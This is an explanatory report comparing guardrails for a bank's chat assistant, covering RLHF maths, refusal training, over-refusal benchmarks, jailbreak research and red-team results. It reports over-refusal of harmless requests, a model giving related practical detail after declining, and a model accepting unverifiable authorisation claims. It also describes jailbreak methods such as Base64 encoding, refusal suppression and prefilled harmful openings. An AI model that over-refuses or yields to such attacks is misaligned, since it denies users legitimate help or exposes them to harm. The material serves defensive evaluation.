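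The gap between two rewards therefore reflects how consistently annotators prefer one answer, not how much harm the other would do. If nine in ten annotators prefer the refusal, the gap settles at about 2.2, whether the alternative is a careless remark about gold or a recipe for poison. Only the gap matters, because adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Maximising reward at a price

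The developer now trains the main model to earn more reward without moving too far from where it started. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model. The training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The average is over answers that π itself generates. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)] over answers y from π

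The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as π becomes more likely to give answers that π₀ would rarely give. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the starting model is most often the instruction-tuned one, and a copy of it stays fixed during training for comparison.

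The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that a model trained without enough constraint may exploit those mistakes and generate nonsense that earns a high reward. A guardrail could fail in the same way if the reward model had only learned to score apologies highly.

Suppose the starting model refuses a certain request 20% of the time, a refusal earns 1.5 more reward than an answer, and β = 0.5. If p is the refusal rate after training and an answer earns zero, the training maximises:

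1.5p − 0.5 × [p ln(p/0.2) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.8)]

| Refusal rate p | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 83% | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 1.43 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.61 | 0.70 |

The best refusal rate is about 83%. Beyond that, each extra refusal costs more in divergence than it earns in reward. To find the exact optimum, set the derivative to zero:

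ln(odds of refusal after training) − ln(odds before) = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3

The training therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(3), or about 20. The odds rise from 0.25 (one refusal for every four answers) to 5.02, a refusal rate of 83.4%.

The same result holds for any number of possible answers. The ideal trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). *RLHF Deciphered* mentions earlier work that likens this to Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

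### Why this is not a prohibition

The factor exp(r/β) is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give remains possible after training, whereas a blocklist always blocks a text that matches one of its entries. In the example, the trained model still gives an investment tip one time in six. If its answers are independent, a customer who asks ten times has an 84% chance of getting at least one tip.

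With the same β, a larger reward gap of about 4.15 would raise the refusal rate to 99.9%, but annotators would have to prefer the refusal more than 98% of the time. No finite gap would raise the rate to 100%. Setting β to zero would make always refusing the best policy here, but it would also remove the restraint that stops the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The result also depends on how often the starting model refuses a request with that exact wording. If it refuses a rephrased request only 1% of the time before training, the same reward gap raises that to 17%. If the reward model fails to detect that the rephrased request is disallowed and scores refusing and complying equally, the reward does nothing to raise the refusal rate.

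Over-refusal comes from the opposite mistake. If the starting model refuses a harmless question about gold storage fees 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly gives refusals half the usual bonus, the refusal rate rises to about 4%.

Real training only approximates this optimum, because it runs for a limited time and learns from the answers the model happens to generate. If an operator makes the model always choose its most likely next token, an 83% tendency to refuse may look like a firm rule. But a small change in the prompt's wording can make an answer more likely than a refusal, so that the model answers every time.

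### From human choices to written policies

OpenAI published the InstructGPT method in March 2022. Anthropic followed in April with an assistant trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Much of the later work changes where the reward comes from. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI summarise several of these methods. With AI feedback, which Anthropic used in its Constitutional AI work of 2022, a language model makes some of the judgements that people would otherwise make. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into separate clauses to give the model more detailed feedback.

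Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model the policy itself. Developers put the written policy in front of a prompt and record a reasoning model's reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policy discards unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model must learn to recall and apply it. They then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The developer can't change the policy later just by editing a document, as an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can.

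Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training makes a model judge the user's intent when it should judge its own answer. When they asked o3 for the same hazardous technical details in two ways, it refused the more suspicious-sounding request and fully answered the neutral one. Their alternative, safe-completion training, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model to choose among a full answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

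In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness h and another scores its safety s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, h × s. These invented scores show how it might work for the question "Should I put my savings into gold?":

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, put half of them into gold." | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Gold does well in a crisis, so many savers hold some." | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
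| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't advise you, but I can explain how gold differs from a savings account." | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Because the reward is the product of the two scores, a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. With a sum, helpfulness could partly make up for being unsafe. The bare refusal also gets little reward, so training encourages the model to offer something useful and safe instead.

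OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse any request that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it should consider whether its answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier, so it can still give general information. If the user openly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

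To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. On malicious prompts, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with good alternatives a higher one.

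The human evaluation is better evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30%. OpenAI also reports larger gains for GPT-5 over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

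### What laboratories report using in 2026

Developers still use human feedback, but as one of several methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes post-training that aims to align the model's behaviour with a written constitution. Anthropic also hires crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model. It does not name an algorithm in its summary of the training process. OpenAI likewise uses trained refusals as only one of its safeguards for Astra.

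Research has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's safe completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives instead of only refusing.

Operators shouldn't assume that all chat models have had equally thorough refusal training. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) reports safe-response rates from 14.8% to 83.7% for several small instruction-tuned models without any external filter.

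### Competing aims in one model

A chat model uses the same weights to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that many jailbreaks work by making these aims conflict. For example, an instruction can be harmless in itself but make a refusal hard to phrase. A model that has learned to follow harmless instructions may follow this one too, and once it has begun to comply, it may continue because sudden refusals are rare in ordinary text.

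The researchers tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 gave disallowed answers to 25% of the requests, compared with none when the instructions were reversed. Asking it to begin with an agreeable opening worked on 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral opening. The first difference, eight requests against none, is more convincing than the second, seven against two, which could be chance.

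Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective includes the KL penalty and, in its main version, an extra reward for continuing ordinary text well, so training always balances safety against staying close to the original text predictor. Wei and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models will solve the problem, and they suggest teaching human values from the start of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also proposes beginning alignment during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text.

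The annotators' preferences conflict as well. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that standard RLHF reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so improving one quality can damage another. Giving safety more weight often makes the model refuse too much. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

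### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

Pretraining teaches a model to handle a huge variety of languages, formats and encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in forms that annotators can read. As a result, the model can interpret a request in an unusual form, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over to that form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

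Their clearest example is encoded requests, where greater capability made a model less safe. GPT-4 gave disallowed answers to 34% of the 32 requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, because it usually couldn't read the encoding or produce an intelligible reply.

Developers can train against known attacks, but the protection may not extend far beyond them. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's other attacks worked on it.

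Those models are long out of date, and their percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The mismatch is easier to find in recent work. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models with eight or nine billion weights on preferred and rejected answers. On a test set of seven types of request, from plain ones to simple disguises, the models gave disallowed answers 0% to 3.8% of the time. On a larger and more varied collection of jailbreaks, they gave disallowed answers 3.4% to 21.8% of the time.

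Wei and colleagues conclude that a safety mechanism needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a weaker filter can't flag content it is unable to interpret. This is a fair objection to relying on a small encoder alone, but it applies less to activation probes, which use the deployed model's own internal representations.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They sent 330 harmful instructions to two small open chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma repeated stock openings just as often.

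The researchers then took the versions of these models without safety training and started each answer with a stock refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the refusal, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. A model can continue a refusal sensibly without safety training because it has learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a refusal opening more likely.

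This leaves a weakness, which a little arithmetic makes clear. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability that the rest follows:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer falls from 45% to 0.09%, which looks excellent in a test, but anything that gets the model past the opening raises it to 90%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%.

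RLHF has trouble correcting this by itself. It scores answers that the model generates, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one. Human-written example answers don't provide that practice either, since nobody naturally starts a harmful explanation and then refuses halfway. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the training signal is concentrated on the early tokens and leaves the later ones incompletely trained.

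Shallow refusals are also easy to remove by accident. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on an ordinary collection of dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rate barely changed. A modified training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values limited Llama's rate to 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. If the bank fine-tunes an open model on its own customer conversations, it should repeat its safety tests afterwards, even though the new data contain nothing harmful.

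#### Training the model to recover

To make refusals deeper, Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples from harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time, and otherwise to break off with a refusal after being given up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve its normal behaviour, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

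| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair made the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older model, the share judged better fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair worked best against the attack that most resembled the new examples. It only halved the success rate of attacks using machine-optimised text, and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's refusals.

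Later papers disagree about how effective deeper training can be. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) calls it "helpful but incomplete". It attributes this to the model's general tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which an attacker can exploit by inserting harmful text anywhere in the answer. It proposes training the model on the most damaging of several random insertions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still relies on the start of the answer to control the rest, but replaces the stock refusal there with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision.

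*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) starts from the finding that a model can still represent harm internally after it has begun a harmful answer. If the system inserts, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than those at the answer's last token. The paper's repair is therefore much like an activation probe.

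An answer that opens with a refusal can still be unsafe. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one test, it wouldn't name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and many of these answers discouraged drug use. Still, a tester who only looks for refusal phrases would count all of them as successes.

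### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model refuses harmless requests because they look dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe ones so that a model can't get a perfect score by never refusing. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a process", a routine computer operation. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse to answer.

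Nguyen and colleagues used the safe prompts to compare three kinds of training on their three open models. "Imitation" is ordinary SFT. "Imitation with reasoning" adds a written justification before each decision. "Preference pairs" is ORPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. ORPO is the closest of the three to RLHF, but the model doesn't learn from its own answers as it would in RLHF. The attack success rates are for the larger collection of jailbreaks.

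| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference pairs | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference pairs | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 35.3% | 62.4% |
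| Qwen3-8B | Imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Imitation alone was the worst choice because it left the models easy to attack and quick to refuse harmless prompts. Preference pairs gave the best protection on every model, but the models still refused about a third of the safe prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the imitation methods used 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them ordinary harmless instructions, while the preference method used 11,179 prompts from a safety collection. More harmless examples might have reduced the preference method's over-refusal.

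The researchers also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. By this count, Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of the safe prompts even before the training, so some of those refusals may have been ordinary answers that contained a listed phrase. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used a language model to classify the answers instead. A model trained on fixed refusals refused only 76.0% of the unsafe prompts, even though it also refused 9.2% of the safe ones.

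Newer tests cover longer conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a successor to XSTest, with 580 prompts of 12 types, and a second benchmark of multi-turn scenarios. It also distinguishes partial refusals from full ones, which is useful now that developers train models to give limited answers.

Commercial models appear to do much better than these small research models. Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. These results are for models without the extra classifiers Anthropic runs in production. The Claude.ai columns show results with the product's system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation.

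| Claude model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Same, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On Claude.ai, Fable 5 gave a smaller share of harmful responses than Sonnet 5 and also over-refused less, so a model can improve on both measures at once. Within each model, though, the system prompt reduced harmful responses but increased over-refusal. For Fable 5.1, it cut the share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised over-refusal from zero to 0.34%. That is a good tradeoff for most operators, and it requires only written instructions.

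Even 0.34% is more than three times the bank's limit of one wrong block in a thousand. But Anthropic chose its harmless prompts for their sensitive subjects, and most of the bank's customers ask about payments and passwords. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Such figures depend heavily on the prompts. On a harder test set, the Beam model failed to comply with 18.5% of harmless requests.

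### Context and intent

The strongest case for training is that the model can use the whole conversation to choose from many possible answers. A blocklist or an embedding check would probably miss the follow-up question about the gold fund, but a trained model can recognise it as a request for investment advice. The same model can give a fuller answer if the bank's instructions identify the user as a licensed adviser.

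A guard model can receive the same conversation and instructions as the trained model, so access to context alone is not a reason to prefer training. But a guard model usually returns a verdict, while the trained model can ask what the customer has in mind, answer the harmless half of a question or leave out one dangerous detail. These options are most useful when a request's purpose is unclear. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 biology-related prompts, many of which could serve either research or weapons work. In their controlled comparison, safe-completion training was as safe as refusal training. It also raised helpfulness by about half a point on the four-point scale, an improvement that a filter limited to blocking or allowing each prompt could not have made.

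Users supply much of the context, which weakens this argument. Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was slightly more likely than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In long conversations, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or agreed to something it had already refused.

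The model can also have too little context. Outside testers working for Anthropic split some forbidden cybersecurity tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in one case spread them over separate conversations. Fable 5.1 couldn't take the overall objective into account because it never received it. The bank has an advantage over a public chatbot because it knows who has logged in. It can put the customer's identity in the system prompt and instruct the model to ignore anything customers type about their own job or permissions.

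## Testing all three against deliberate attack

The bank's requirement is about customers who aren't trying to evade the check. Some people will try, and a refusal rate measured on ordinary requests or on attacks published last year is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

### Why old jailbreaks overstate safety

Once a jailbreak is public, developers train their models to refuse it and builders of guard models add it to their training examples. A later test with the same prompt then partly measures whether the guardrail was trained on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts and scored new prompts separately from those in public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only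 33.8% of the new ones. Its overall accuracy stayed high because, judging by these numbers, only about one prompt in ten was new.

The new prompts may also have been harder, but difficulty alone should have greatly reduced every guard model's accuracy, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points. A small drop alone isn't a reason to choose a guard model, since one that does badly on public prompts has less accuracy to lose.

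Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. It caught all 1,000 jailbreaks they sampled from those circulating online, but missed 94% of the attacks from each of two methods that write a new prompt for every request. It also let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali.

Fresher prompts solve only part of the problem, because a person who is refused tries something else, and a fixed set of prompts can't adapt that way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

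### What a sound test specifies

A tester should state what the attacker is assumed to know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights and activations, attackers who see the probability of each possible output, and attackers who see only the finished text. The bank's customers see only the text. But if the bank built its assistant from a downloadable model and a public encoder, an attacker could practise on copies of both, and would lack only the stored examples, the threshold and the system prompt.

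The attacker's budget matters just as much, so the results should state how many attempts, hours or dollars the attackers had. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, but an operator usually also needs to know how much effort it takes to break.

Attackers must also be free to change their method once they know which guardrail they face. Running an off-the-shelf attack program isn't enough, since its designers didn't build it to defeat this particular guardrail. People often find attacks that programs miss, so Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

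The target should be the whole product, reached in the way an attacker would reach it, and not the filter or the model alone.

A person or a program then has to judge which answers are harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success, so an answer graded 4 counted as a failed attack. This threshold is fine for ranking guardrails, but it makes all of them look safer than they are. Slater used GPT-4o both to filter answers and to measure the results, so any harm GPT-4o missed could escape both the filter and the count. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

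The same test has to include harmless requests, at the same settings. Otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

### Thirteen set-ups under nine attacks

A June 2025 study by Wang and colleagues meets more of these conditions than most. They tested 13 guardrail set-ups on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the older Vicuna-13B, against nine kinds of attack. Three of the nine adapted to the system under test. The harshest was X-Teaming, in which cooperating language models plan an attack over several turns and revise it as they go.

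The table shows some of the attack success rates. SmoothLLM makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and compares the answers. GradientCuff uses the deployed model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's tendency to refuse. SelfDefend uses a second language model to summarise what the user wants and judge that summary. Llama Guard here is the first version. Both Llama Guard and GuardReasoner check only the request.

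| Guardrail | Llama 3, all nine attacks | Llama 3, X-Teaming | Llama 3, other eight | Vicuna, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91% | 15.2% | 64.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 85% | 23.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 91% | 14.2% | 50.6% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 64% | 8.6% | 41.1% |
| SelfDefend | 15.0% | 94% | 5.1% | 19.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 92% | 3.7% | 15.6% |

GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. On Llama 3, it stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, excluding X-Teaming, on which it had no effect. X-Teaming succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 set-ups. With GradientCuff, it succeeded 64% of the time on Llama 3 but 93% on Vicuna, probably because GradientCuff relies on the underlying model's safety training. An operator who changes models should therefore repeat the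 attack tests even if the guardrail stays the same.

Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attacks on Llama 3 but lowered their success rate by only one percentage point, because Llama 3 would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway. On Vicuna, which refuses much less often, it lowered the success rate by 14 points.

SmoothLLM apparently made Llama 3 easier to attack. Nearly all of the increase comes from one multi-turn attack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps against attacks that end in machine-generated noise. That would explain why it didn't help here, but not why the attack succeeded more often, so the reported increase is somewhat suspect.

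Vicuna was still easier to attack behind at least seven of the 13 guardrail set-ups than Llama 3 was with no guardrail. This may partly reflect differences in safety training, but the models also differ in age and size, and some of the attacks were tailored to one or the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, it gives an operator choosing between a better model and a better filter a reason to look at the model first.

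Some of these defenses also blocked many harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, one version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1%. WildGuard, another guard model, blocked more than 10% when it checked only the request and fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer. Checking the answer evidently helps, because a harmless reply to an alarming question is good evidence that the question was harmless.

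Wang and colleagues also combine five equally weighted measures into one score: attack success, attacks let through, delay, graphics memory and false positives. Prompt Guard ranks first, although it let through 60% of the attacks, and GuardReasoner's request check ranks last. For a bank that cares more about leaks than about graphics memory, the separate measures are more useful than the ranking.

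These guardrails were all designed to counter jailbreaks, and they did much worse on 203 prompt injections, which are instructions planted to redirect a model. The five request checks that Wang and colleagues tested let through 51% to 91% of the injections.

### Commercial filters on fixed prompts

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) covered more commercial products but used only fixed prompts. It compared 22 configurations: five open-source filters, five commercial services, and four general language models with three sets of instructions each. Five prompt sets contained attacks, and five tested whether the filters let legitimate requests through. All five researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services.

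They report weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts that gives more weight to the commoner kind. If every prompt in a set is harmless and a filter allows a share s of them, the formula reduces to:

weighted F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

This flatters the filter. A score of 90% means that it allowed only 82% of the prompts and blocked the other 18%.

| Filter | WildJailbreak | Advanced jailbreaks | Harmless but alarming | Harmless role-play |
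|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 60.8 | 70.6 | 89.6 | 99.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.2 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 78.5 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama Guard | 63.6 | 62.2 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Enkrypt AI | 84.3 | 98.6 | 92.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 77.8 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 89.5 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 97.2 |

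Bedrock's 11.2 means it blocked about 94% of a popular collection of prompts that ask a model to play a harmless role, such as a travel guide. Many jailbreaks also use role-play, so the filter may have learned to react to role-play itself. Unit 42 saw something similar with code. All three platforms it tested blocked at least one harmless request for a code review, and Platform 3 blocked 25.

Azure had a perfect score on the alarming but harmless prompts and nearly the worst possible score on two of the attack sets, as one would expect from a filter that rarely blocks anything. But it did much better on long prompts and injections, so the researchers' configuration may partly explain the poor results.

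Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in security must reduce usefulness or speed. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash fit this well. Asking the model to reason step by step improved its scores on both attack sets in the table, but it then blocked about 30% of alarming but harmless prompts, up from about 7%.

The trade-off doesn't apply to every choice between filters. Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than the one from Guardrails AI on all ten prompt sets and was also faster, so switching to it would not have worsened any of these measures. This comparison also calls for some caution, because the researchers compiled two of the attack sets and took a third from earlier work by their company. Their product got a perfect score on one of the two new sets, where the next best filter scored 84.0.

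### The nearest thing to a three-way comparison

No published study appears to have tested a blocklist, an embedding check and RLHF against the same adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues tested neither blocklists nor embedding checks, and Kumar and colleagues mainly tested finished products that combine several techniques.

Slater comes closest to testing all three, using 520 harmful requests and several defenses. In his system, GPT-4o checks every answer from a base model without safety training. Whenever GPT-4o finds harm, GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule, which is either a regular expression or a stored embedding with its own similarity threshold. In two further runs, Slater kept only one type of rule. He also tested a fixed set of regular expressions, the guard model Llama Guard 4, and the unaided refusals of three instruction-tuned models.

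| What stopped the request | Share of 520 stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regular expressions | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| Regular expressions added during the run | 53.7% | 5.0% |
| Embedding rules added during the run | 6.9% | 0% |
| Refusals by Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.8% | Not reported |
| Refusals by Gemma-2-2B | 67.1% | Not reported |
| Refusals by Phi-3-Mini | 83.7% | Not reported |
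| Llama Guard 4 | 92.1% | 43.1% |

The test favored regular expressions, so it doesn't show that they beat embeddings. Each embedding rule covered only texts close to one example, and a language model chose its threshold. Those thresholds were probably too strict, since they produced no false positives among 260 harmless requests. The 520 requests are also plain, undisguised instructions, and many share stock phrases, which suits pattern matching. When Slater froze a mixture of both rule types halfway through the collection, the rules stopped 68.5% of the remaining half, but an attacker wouldn't keep to the same collection.

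Llama Guard 4 missed 7.88% of the harmful requests, a smaller share than any of the three models answered. But it also flagged 224 of the 520 harmless ones, or 43%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about one in 470 of the requests it blocked would be harmful. Slater took the harmless requests from an Anthropic collection that includes people provoking a chatbot, so some of the flags may have been justified. Even a quarter of that false positive rate would be far too high for the bank.

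The three instruction-tuned models are small, so Slater's test says little about how the largest commercial models would do.

### Red teams against deployed systems

The best evidence of how well these guardrails withstand deliberate attack comes from people who try to break the finished product. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests.

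Anthropic has run two large trials of its Constitutional Classifiers. In the first, described by Sharma and colleagues, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version with far fewer false positives to the public for a week. According to the company, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Attackers spent similar hours on both versions but broke only the one that refused little enough traffic to be practical. Red teams also found one serious vulnerability in the later system that uses an activation probe.

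The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute has tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from roughly ten minutes to seven hours.

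That progress is narrow. Davies reports that breaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so a model can be hard to break on the subject its developer cares about most and easy to break on everything else. Davies also found that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation, so more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards. The bank can't assume that a more capable model will protect the bank's own rules, which no developer has worked on.

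These times are for specialists, and most people would take longer. Automation may shorten them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The newest comparison, which measures cost in dollars, comes from a press release by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

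| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference. Expert-guided attacks produced 385 of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, while random combinations produced the other 63 from twice as many attempts.

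Even with no successes in 1,500 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 0.2%. The result also does not cover unpublished techniques, and FAR.AI itself calls the standard it tests against a minimum. The figures do establish that two developers had left themselves open to publicly available methods and two others had not.

Outsiders usually can't switch off either RLHF or the classifiers around the model, so they can't tell from any of these tests how much each contributed to the protection.

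### What filters cannot guarantee

Testing can find failures but can't prove that none remain. Two groups of researchers have argued that some failures are unavoidable.

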